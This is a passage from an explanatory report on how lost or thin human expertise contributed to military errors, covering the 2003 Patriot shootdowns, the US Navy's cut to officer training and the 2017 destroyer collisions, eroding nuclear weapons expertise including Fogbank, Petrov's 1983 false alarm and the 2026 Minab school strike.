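One explanation for the shootdowns is the number of flights, which has little to do with the crews. The Defense Science Board notes that about 60 Patriot units were watching all those flights, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point. Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is about one in 20,000. But two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets is a poor record for the decision to fire, which the crews were there to check.

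Faulty identification equipment is the strongest rival explanation for the loss of the Tornado. The British board concluded that a working IFF reply would have prevented the launch. According to the Defense Science Board, the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. A reliable system would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same Patriot crew. But because the fault was well known, good training would have taught Patriot crews that an aircraft that does not reply may still be friendly.

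Interference and design matter more in the F/A-18 case. The false track would not have appeared without the interference. Units had also been using standby to prevent firing, so an order to leave standby sounded like preparation but had the effect of firing. A control that required someone to approve each launch could have prevented the accident without making anyone more skilled. A tactical director who knew the system thoroughly might also have prevented it, but it is risky to rely on someone remembering which mode the system is in during an apparent missile attack.

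The Defense Science Board also blamed poor links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. Training probably contributed to both losses, but nobody can measure how much, and fixing the equipment alone might have prevented either one.

### The same technology in the Navy

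Kahn and colleagues show that the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can do much the same as Patriot. It can identify objects automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless someone intervenes. But the Army preferred the automatic mode, while the Navy had several qualified sailors help to identify each object, even when the system could do it for them.

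Navy training also encouraged more suspicion of the equipment. A 1991 manual warns that IFF may not be working properly and tells crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. A Patriot crew trained this way might have suspected an IFF fault when the Tornado did not reply. But the manual also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. With only seconds to decide, a Navy crew following that advice might have fired as well.

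The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. In 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They erred because, under great stress, they failed to take in what the system displayed, not because they trusted it too much.

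The Navy then spent more than ten years studying how its crews made decisions. Hawley and colleagues report that the Navy concluded crews needed practice in ambiguous situations and training as a team as well as individually. The Army could have used these lessons before 2003. Hawley later searched two decades of Patriot documents on human performance and found no mention of the *Vincennes*.

The comparison supports the view that a service can choose how much its people rely on a machine, whatever the machine can do. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's choice was safer. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either system, and the cautious manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from that disaster. Ships also have room for more people than a Patriot van.

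### What the Army repaired

The most direct fix was a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent before the system can fire at a target. It has the same effect as keeping the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls it a step back from fully automated operation. Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, but a crew that believed the computer's label, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, would have consented to fire.

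The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire and tried a larger battalion command centre modelled on those of Aegis ships. The Army included situations like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong.

Crews may learn past accidents as one more routine if these are simply added to a course. They would then recognise a false missile caused by interference, but not an unfamiliar error with a different cause. Hawley and colleagues therefore wanted crews to face many kinds of surprise, and to learn why the software fails as well as when.

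The Army Research Laboratory and the Army's air-defence school tried deliberate practice with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. In this method, learners work repeatedly on difficult cases chosen to improve particular skills, while an expert watches and corrects them. Hawley reports that the trial went well and that the soldiers liked it, but gives no scores. Afterwards, units could get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method, which the laboratory's team considered the most important part.

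### What it left unrepaired

When the Army tested a major software upgrade a few years after the war, the crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. They had attended their training sessions but had not reached the required standard, and the testers rewrote many of the test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. An Army evaluation concluded that the new software demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley says that the people who requested the upgrade's release still mostly ignored these problems.

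Under Army procedures, if a test revealed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to submit a plan to correct it, and the evaluators tracked the plan's progress. If a test revealed poor training, the evaluators could tell the commands responsible but had no authority to demand a plan. A shortage of skill could therefore appear in test after test without anyone having to fix it.

By 2011 the Pentagon's head of operational testing was again reporting that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's standard. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the courses were still not much longer and that the Army still moved crews on before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

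### Crew training after the reforms

A separate study, *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), found much the same. The researchers interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air-defence school and 30 from working units, and watched crews prepare to deploy. The training was often intense, with simulated air battles of 20 to 45 minutes followed by a review, but it still mostly taught procedures. Apart from setting priorities, crews faced a situation that called for a real decision only once or twice a day. Crews that did badly usually repeated the same battle or a close variation until they got it right.

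Junior soldiers still held important posts. The assistant in the van is normally a sergeant, but Graves and colleagues saw specialists, who rank below sergeants, and one private doing the job. Each battery had a trainer, usually a lieutenant or sergeant who also had another job and often had little preparation for the role. One unit appointed a specialist as its trainer because of staff turnover and his knack for teaching. The experienced people who might have taught beginners were often elsewhere.

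The Army's rules also left crews less to decide. Some deployments came with strict instructions on when to fire and whose permission to seek. Such rules may prevent accidents, but they also remove some of the practice crews need to recognise when the computer is wrong.

Graves and colleagues developed a desktop program to provide more of that practice. Users make a series of decisions in an invented air battle and then receive feedback. Soldiers who tried it at Fort Bragg reported a significant improvement in six of 11 areas of understanding and skill. They rated themselves before and after the training, so the results do not establish that they could catch more errors. A test with seeded errors might have shown whether they could.

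This work ended in May 2016, and because the Army moves its crews quickly, few of the soldiers it describes are likely to hold the same posts in 2026. The researchers gave the training program to the air-defence school and several units, but crews also need time to use it. Whether today's crews are better at catching Patriot's mistakes depends on how long they train, how long they stay in the job, and whether their tests include unfamiliar errors.

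## What happened when the US Navy cut its training for ship's officers?

In 2003 the US Navy closed the course that taught new officers to run a ship and gave them computer discs to study at sea instead. Seven years later a senior admiral told Congress that this had failed, and the Navy was still rebuilding the training more than a decade after that. The Navy had automated only the teaching. Officers still steered ships and avoided traffic themselves, so this is a case of poor training rather than of people losing practice because a machine did their work. In 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships and 17 sailors died. The cut probably contributed, but fatigue, overwork and a confusing steering console also played a part, and nobody can say how many of the deaths better training would have prevented.

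### Six discs in place of a school

According to *Military Readiness* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, new surface warfare officers, who run the Navy's ships, used to spend six months at a school in Newport, Rhode Island. (The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) gives the length as 16 weeks.) Instructors taught them navigation, ship handling, engineering and maintenance, partly on simulators. From January 2003, the Navy sent them straight to their first ship with six discs, which they had to study while leading a division of sailors full time. They later went to Newport for three weeks.

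The Navy wanted officers to become useful sooner. They had been taking about 24 months to qualify, by which time their first tour at sea was nearly over. After the change, they took about 16 months. The Navy also saved the cost of the school and of moving each officer twice. Officials told GAO that this came to about $50 million a year. Bowman, Crawford and Mehay (2009) estimated the saving at about $29 million in *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Computer-based Training*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, but warned that this figure left out the time people aboard ship spent teaching.

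The plan relied on those people as mentors, but the Navy was also cutting crews. Between 2001 and 2009, the average number of enlisted sailors fell by 15 percent on cruisers and 17 percent on destroyers. Leaders on 11 ships told GAO that recruits who had learned from computers needed more teaching when they arrived, and that fewer people were available to teach them.

### Measuring cost instead of skill

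Bowman and colleagues analysed tests that 733 officers took when they arrived in Newport for the three-week course, and interviewed 17 of them. The questions came from the discs, which the officers should already have finished. Two years into the new system, fewer than three-quarters of those arriving reached the pass mark of 75 percent. Fourteen of the 17 disliked the discs, and one admitted cheating to get through them. Six served on ships where the captain held classes, and found them very helpful.

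Officers from some types of ship did worse than others, but most of these gaps disappeared after three weeks in a classroom. The missing knowledge may therefore have been easy to teach, although most of the tests covered facts and rules. Bowman and colleagues also had no scores from graduates of the old course, so they could show that the discs taught badly and unevenly, but not how much less able the officers had become.

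The Navy did not have the data to tell how the cut affected officers' performance. GAO found in 2010 that the Navy tracked the cost and length of training but not how well people did their jobs afterwards. It also lacked reliable figures for how long they took to qualify. In 2005 cruisers and destroyers submitted only 6 percent of the required monthly reports on qualifications, and the Navy had no baseline from before the training cut. A shorter qualification time would have been weak evidence anyway, because the captain decides when an officer qualifies, so it could reflect either faster learning or a lower standard.

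In one direct comparison, the Navy taught some enlisted engineering students the old way and others with a mixture of computers and instructors. The second group remembered more, which suggests that the problem with the officers' discs was the lack of a teacher, not the use of a computer. But the Navy ran this test only once and did not check how the students did after they joined their ships.

GAO found that cruisers and destroyers had too few serious accidents each year between 2001 and 2009 to show a clear trend, so the Navy got no warning from accident figures.

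### A partial return to the classroom

Captains noticed the problem first, and one set up a classroom aboard ship. In 2008 the admiral in charge of surface forces ordered a three-week introductory course, taught by volunteers. Wills reports in *Circles in Surface Warfare Training* that Admiral John Harvey called the training discs a "flat-out failure" before a congressional committee in 2010.

The discs were part of a wider reform meant to train sailors throughout their careers. Navy Times' *Navy's massive training overhaul faces long-term threat* (2018) reports that the Navy never paid enough of the initial costs. The reform cut funding for school instructors by 21 percent before it collapsed in 2009.

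In 2012 the Navy opened an eight-week course for new officers, and in 2014 it added a four-week course for officers between their first and second tours. By 2016 the two courses lasted 14 weeks in total, but officers took only nine of those weeks before or soon after joining their first ship. The first course covered about half of the basic knowledge officers needed to qualify, and they had to learn the rest aboard ship.

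### The collisions

On the night of 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was crossing a crowded sea lane. The crew on the bridge failed to tell apart two ships close together, and did not properly work out how near they would pass. The team below, who should have been following traffic on radar, did not know that the container ship *ACX Crystal* was nearby. The officer in charge of the bridge broke standing orders by not calling the captain, and finally ordered a sharp turn. The officer who was supposed to relay it to the helm froze. *ACX Crystal* struck the destroyer's side, and seven sailors died.

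On 21 August the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore before dawn. The helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, so the captain ordered another sailor to control the speed from a second console. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that the controls no longer worked and reported a steering failure. The crew had also unlinked the throttles without realising it, so when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, only the left propeller slowed. The right one kept driving at 20 knots and swung the ship further left, across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died in the collision. The steering had worked throughout, but the crew, like the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready", did not know what state their machine was in.

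### What the inquiries found

The U.S. Navy review covered both collisions and two less serious accidents that year, and found poor seamanship in all four. It concluded that officers depended too much on learning on the job. A new officer's first job on the bridge was to give orders to the helm, but new officers arrived without the knowledge to do it. How well they learned aboard depended on the captain and crew. All four ships had nevertheless passed their navigation checks, which did not adequately test crews in heavy traffic or emergencies.

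The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the deaths on the *McCain* and found that the probable cause was weak oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

The inquiries also found many other causes. According to the Navy's review, fatigue contributed to both collisions. The *McCain*'s captain had waited an extra hour to call the full navigation team to their posts, partly to let people sleep. Ships based in Japan had so many missions that they ran out of time to train, and headquarters dealt with expired training certificates mainly by rescheduling the training. Three important members of the *McCain*'s watch were on loan from another ship, and nobody had trained them on the differences between the two ships' equipment.

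The steering controls were also at fault. NTSB findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker state that the touch-screen system's design made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written instructions did not explain how to transfer control between stations. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also cites the lack of radio contact between the two ships as a factor.

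### How much the training cut explains

Some retired officers blamed training for the Navy's ship accidents. In September 2017 the NPR reporter Tom Bowman, in *Navy Officials Examine Training Procedures After Ship Accidents*, quoted Kevin Eyer, a former captain of three ships, who called training the "primary root cause". Another former captain, Bryan McGrath, said the difference between officers trained before and after 2003 was "night and day".

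The dates complicate this. Junior officers serve two two-year tours, so most of those on a bridge in 2017 must have joined after classroom teaching returned in 2012. Captains have usually served for at least 16 years, so most of them would have attended the old school. The officers who had studied from discs were mostly mid-career, running departments and teaching junior officers. They may have passed on less than their predecessors would have, as in Ide's model of novices who learn from weaker experts, but nobody measured this.

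A more direct link is that the Navy had only partly restored the training it had cut. Officers who joined in 2016 got nine weeks of initial schooling, compared with four to six months for those who joined in 2002. More practice at judging how close ships would pass might well have helped on the *Fitzgerald*, where the crew failed at basic tasks.

The officers' course would have helped less on the *McCain*, because enlisted sailors were working the consoles and the course was never meant for them. A longer general course also wouldn't have taught anyone the quirks of that touch screen. Clearer controls, or an hour's practice on them, would probably have helped more.

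Longer schooling doesn't guarantee good seamanship either. Merchant officers have to meet international standards and prove their time at sea, which Navy officers did not have to do. But the Navy's review cites more than 1,600 tests of merchant mariners by a civilian institute. In those tests, 36 percent turned left when a collision was imminent, which the review counts as poor seamanship, and 35 percent could not tune their radar properly.

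### Rebuilding the training

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) describes a plan to triple the hours of ship-driving training that officers receive early in their careers. Before the collisions, they received 174 hours. The Navy had raised this to 203 by January 2019, and in June it added a four-week course of 158 hours. It planned to reach 535 hours in 2021, with new simulator centres in San Diego and Norfolk. The Norfolk centre was due to open fully in January 2023. The programme was expected to cost about $467 million up to 2025, more than the roughly $400 million that, by GAO's figure, the Navy had saved in the eight years it used the discs.

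The Navy also began to measure skill. In early 2018, independent inspectors tested 164 officers who had recently qualified to take charge of a bridge. They had some concerns about 108 and serious concerns about 29. The other 27 did well. These officers had joined after the Navy brought back classroom training, so the shorter courses had not been enough. Part of the problem was how captains awarded the qualification. Officers in one group told GAO that they had qualified without standing a watch at sea.

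Early results from the new four-week course were encouraging. After a trial version, eighteen students who had never served at sea took the same test, and some did better than qualified officers with more than a year's experience. But the group was small, and the results do not show how much the students would remember on a ship. GAO criticised the Navy for planning to stop the tests after 2021, about three years before anyone who had taken the full training would finish a first tour. The Navy accepted GAO's recommendation to keep testing.

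GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the Navy had made only small changes to the careers of ship's officers. They still moved between departments and types of ship, although officers who thought specialising would prepare them better outnumbered those who preferred the existing system by four to one. Only 33 percent of ship's officers stayed for ten years, compared with 45 percent in similar parts of the Navy. To make up for these departures, the Navy took in more new officers than its ships needed, so each got less practice on the bridge.

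### How long it took

About two years after the 2003 closure, the school's own tests raised doubts. The first remedial course came after five years and the public admission of failure after seven. Proper classroom teaching returned after nine years, and the full programme was due after 18. Navy officials told GAO that they might need 16 years or more to know whether the changes had produced better captains. For officers who took the new course in 2019, that means 2035 at the earliest, 32 years after the closure.

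The Navy noticed the problem sooner than the imaginary intelligence corps that cut its intake, probably because its new officers went straight to work under captains who remembered better-prepared ones. The same weakness could go unnoticed for longer in an analyst whose software produces good reports. But although the Navy knew by 2010 that the training discs had failed, seven years later it still had no regular test of whether its officers could drive a ship.

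### Bringing back the stars

The Navy has also revived celestial navigation, the skill of working out a ship's position from the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. Satellite positioning had made it unnecessary in daily work. In 2011, after the cruiser USS *Port Royal* ran aground off Hawaii, the Navy opened a four-week course for ships' navigators that taught the skill again. The course also taught them to plot positions on paper charts, as a basis for understanding electronic ones.

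According to the U.S. Navy review, warships must be able to navigate safely without electronic aids or radar when necessary. The older methods are useful even when the electronics are working, because a navigator who can find the ship's position independently can tell if the satellite position is wrong. The Navy did not need every officer to be able to make this check, and it made the skill part of the training for one specialist job.

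Restoring the training did not immediately restore competence. The Navy later opened the course, by then five weeks long, to senior quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who keep track of a ship's position. Many had learned mostly on the job because their initial school did not become compulsory until 2015. In 2017 the review reported that 45 percent of them were failing to complete the course. The main obstacles were the rules for avoiding collisions and the basics of plotting on a chart, rather than navigating by the stars.

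## What has the loss of nuclear weapons expertise shown?

Navy officers still drove ships every day after their school closed, but American nuclear weapons designers lost their most important form of practice when the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, they have relied on computer simulations to judge whether ageing weapons would work. The best judges of those simulations were designers who had checked their own predictions against real tests, and most of them have reached or are near retirement age.

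It is hard to measure how this has affected designers' judgement, because mistakes stay hidden without test explosions. The clearest loss is in manufacturing, where the United States could not readily remake a material it had produced in the 1980s. Most of this expertise disappeared because people retired and practice stopped, not because machines took over their work. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when experts leave and feedback ends, but weak evidence of how fast automation alone erodes skills.

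### Trusting a simulation

Two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, interviewed dozens of current and retired staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that design the nuclear parts of American weapons. Their 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), describes simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code. The physics behind them is well established, but nobody can solve all the equations for a real weapon, so every program uses approximations. One designer thought the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 percent.

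Designers used nuclear tests to correct their computer programs. They compared the predicted size of an explosion with the measured one and adjusted the program to match. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the result came within 25 percent of it. Even a correct prediction could mislead them, because a test mostly produced an overall result that several different models might explain. A model that fitted one set of conditions could be completely wrong in others. Designers could not check by putting instruments inside the bomb, because it would then not work.

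Designers therefore needed a sense of which parts of a program to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By different counts, the country had between 50 and 70 experienced designers in the late 1980s. One of them tried to write down what designers knew in a classified textbook but gave up.

An earlier pause in testing suggests that this judgement weakens without feedback. In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for three years. Designers relied more on their computer programs and came to doubt them less, especially after some senior staff left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how much weapons would be affected as their tritium, a radioactive gas, decayed over time. This cast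 doubt on many of the weapons the country already had.

Designers recounted this story from memory some 30 years later, and many designers opposed a permanent test ban. Still, the story describes a specific prediction that failed, which is harder to dismiss than a general warning. It also resembles what critics of military AI fear, because people relied on a computer, lost the means of checking it, and grew more confident. At a Los Alamos discussion in 1993, one participant worried that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

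But nuclear tests were never as conclusive as people might suppose. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles, points out that the United States only once test-fired a ballistic missile with a live nuclear warhead and let it explode, in 1962. Confidence in the weapons had always rested on expert judgement, which drew on nuclear tests and many other experiments. The end of testing removed the most decisive check on that judgement, but others remained.

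### Can a country forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If building them depends partly on tacit knowledge, a country that stopped for long enough would have to rediscover some of that knowledge, even with complete written records.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is largely historical. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. They wrote in The Independent that Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the original project. The chief Soviet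 designer said that his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Iraq bought advanced equipment and weapons-related software, but had no bomb by 1991, after about 15 years of work. A shortage of skilled people held it back, though so did an Israeli air strike on its reactor in 1981.

There are good objections, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which keeps people from abandoning a new programme too early. People can also learn some of the same skills by working in nuclear power stations or with conventional explosives. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much help from anyone who had built a bomb before. That would be surprising if hands-on teaching were essential.

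In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. The title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates that they succeeded. But they only had to produce a design, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is needed to turn a design into a working weapon.

These objections do not refute the more modest claim that records are not enough and that recovery takes time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse, alongside changes in materials, institutions and how people think about the weapons.

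All the successful programmes could also explode a bomb to find out whether they had recovered the skill, a kind of test that a staff checking forecasts or war plans usually lacks.

### The material nobody could remake

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of production in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

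The NNSA recognised the danger at the start and planned to build a new Fogbank plant early, practise in the pilot plant, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot work to other weapons. It also soon dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

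In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

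Some commentators took the Fogbank delay as proof that the country was losing its nuclear expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that GAO had found terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical ability. GAO's timeline partly supports the Center's view, since the year lost in opening the new plant almost exactly matches the year's delay to the warhead. But the NNSA needed that year because it had to relearn the process. In answers the Center published, the NNSA said that retirements had complicated the work, but that it had solved all the problems and the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

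Keeping the old staff might not have been enough. Later in 2009, Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that the original process had left an essential impurity in the material, which modern cleaning methods removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could have repeated the process but not explained why it worked.

The search for a substitute also shows that simulation can partly make up for lost expertise. In 2000, Los Alamos's models could not establish whether another material would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred Fogbank, which had been through nuclear tests. By 2007, the models had improved enough for the laboratory to plan to certify a substitute. But without a nuclear test, nobody could check directly whether this greater confidence was justified.

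### An overseer who could not oversee

The same GAO report describes poor oversight of work on another weapon, the B61 bomb. The Air Force had appointed an officer to monitor the NNSA's refurbishment of the bomb day to day. According to Air Force officials, he lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job and did not alert them to serious concerns about the testing. The Air Force did not object to the missing tests until the NNSA was preparing for full production. It then secured more tests, but the NNSA planned to finish them only after the refurbished bombs were back in service.

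More expertise would not have solved every problem. Competent reviewers from Livermore, the rival laboratory, recommended delaying production for further tests, but they could not require a delay, and the NNSA went ahead to meet its schedule.

### Retirements and recruitment

The Chiles Commission found in 1999 that more than 34 percent of the nuclear weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly over 20 percent of all American scientists and engineers. Among weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60 percent were between 50 and 65. New designers needed to work alongside experienced ones for five years or more, so there was little time left for the older designers to pass on what they knew.

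The government had created much of this problem when it shrank the workforce after the Cold War by hiring few people and encouraging early retirement. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The plant in Tennessee where the NNSA later struggled with Fogbank hired 60 people for weapons work and lost over 1,200. Students no longer knew much about the laboratories, and many graduate students in the relevant subjects were foreigners who could not get security clearance. Even so, the commission concluded that the programme was "not in crisis".

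Later reviews differed on how well the government was responding. In 2001 a panel that assessed the nuclear stockpile for Congress found deep problems with morale and personnel. In 2005 GAO reported that about 37 percent of workers with critical skills were at or near retirement age, but judged efforts to recruit and keep such workers generally effective. In 2006 the Defense Science Board warned that the country might lose important skills in missiles and other strategic weapons within a decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Strategic Strike Skills Are Fading, DSB Warns*, the board doubted that existing missile experts could cope with unexpected failures.

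Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce* describes how the Pentagon then asked the board to build on the 1999 report, with Chiles again in charge. The resulting 2008 study of nuclear deterrence skills raised concerns that the country would not sustain the competence it needed. It also noted a widespread belief that the nation was no longer committed to nuclear deterrence, which made the field less attractive to talented people.

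These reviews mostly recorded staff numbers, ages and vacancies. Such figures can indicate a shortage, but not whether a newly trained designer judges a simulation as well as the person who retired.

### Training designers without tests

Nuclear tests had also been the final check on a designer's competence. The Chiles Commission called the end of testing the most drastic change in how design groups passed on knowledge, and urged the laboratories to find new ways to judge both their training and their designers' competence. Los Alamos had started a course in weapons design in 1996, and Sandia, which was responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, had started a two-year programme for new staff in 1998. In 1999, neither laboratory had a way to measure how well its training worked.

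Without nuclear tests, the laboratories have mainly checked designers' judgment through experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, data from past tests, and independent review by the rival laboratory. Designers can predict an experiment's result and see whether they were right, which gives them some of the feedback they lost. Data from past tests are a weaker check if the designer already knows the result, or if earlier designers adjusted the computer program to fit it. Reviewers at the rival laboratory can catch careless assumptions, but they may miss the same errors if both laboratories have lost their staff with nuclear testing experience.

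The commission also proposed a paid reserve, like the military's, of former weapons workers who could return in an emergency and help train newcomers. The reserve would help only while those people are alive and remember the work, and a designer who was 30 when testing ended turned 64 in 2026.

The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) describes lasting difficulties in recruiting, developing and keeping the people who protect nuclear materials and sites. It forecasts that demand for technical skills will rise as college enrolments fall. These people are security specialists, but some of the same pressures also affect weapons designers. Federal oversight jobs have been less secure too. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed as many as 350 NNSA employees and reversed most of the dismissals within days, according to the Associated Press. This evidence doesn't show how well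 today's designers can judge a simulation, and the results of any test of that skill would probably be kept secret.

### What Petrov knew

Soviet early warning was the opposite case, because satellites and a computer watched for missiles but an expert still checked their reports. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

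David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the Cold War arms race that draws on interviews with Petrov, describes him as an engineer who had helped write the system's manual and took only occasional shifts in the bunker. He knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service the year before and that they still had faults.

He also reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles. Operators watching the satellite's pictures could not see a launch. Ground radars had picked up nothing, although real missiles would not have come within their range for several minutes.

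Any thoughtful officer might have doubted that a real attack would use only five missiles. Judging how far to trust the satellites required experience with the system, and Petrov's experience probably made him more willing to act on his doubts. He still could not tell what had gone wrong. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure he was right.

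One correct decision cannot show how good his judgement was. Almost all such alarms are false, so an officer who dismissed every one would also have been right that night, but disastrously wrong in a real attack. To measure the skill, the Soviet military would have had to test whether officers could tell true alarms from false ones in a realistic mixture of both.

Petrov's account also came years later, and nobody knows what another officer would have done. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders. He thought they might have reported an attack. If so, what Moscow's leaders were told depended on who happened to be on duty.

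## Have errors in recent AI-assisted wars been traced to lost expertise?

No public evidence traces an error in a recent AI-assisted war to human checkers who had lost their skills or never learned them. When American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, the reported causes were old data, ignored warnings, haste and deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Israel's signals intelligence unit is a closer case, because former commanders say its focus on technology weakened its analysis. But one of its analysts gave an accurate warning before the Hamas attack of October 2023, and a superior dismissed it. In Somalia, civilian deaths rose after the US military introduced Maven, but the figures include no information about the people who checked the targets.

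### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran. The intended target seems to have been a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead in the Minab strike, including 123 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. This replaced an earlier official figure of 168, which Amnesty International (2026) had used in March. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave the highest toll, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July report for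 CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The school stood on land that had once been part of the base. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database that still listed the school as part of the base.

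Bloomberg investigated the strike in September, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

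So someone in the American system had caught this error seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about flaws in its databases, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of the analysts assigned to them, according to The Decoder.

Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed more recent warnings, carried in some databases, that the information on possible Iranian targets was very old. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

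In Bloomberg's somewhat different account, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a separate database, or if commanders saw them but the staff below them did not. The difference matters because a commander who overrides a warning has made a choice, whereas a staff officer who is reassured by the lack of an alert is showing automation bias, though either could happen without any loss of skill.

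### Who should have caught it

DIA analysts were responsible for the Minab site's record, Central Command's staff for vetting the target list, and commanders for approving it. The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, but none of them reviewed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the number of these specialists by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 across the department, by Bloomberg's count. Politico's sources gave a smaller reduction, from around 200 to fewer than 40, according to torre.news' *Pentagon gutted civilian watchdogs before Iran school strike*. According to both reports, Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The Daily Beast notes that Hegseth could not close the offices completely because Congress had approved them.

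This is the clearest loss of verification capacity in the case, but automation did not cause it. Hegseth said the units did not contribute to "lethality", which is a judgement about what the military should value, not a claim that software could do their work. No comparable figures have emerged for the analysts who vet targets.

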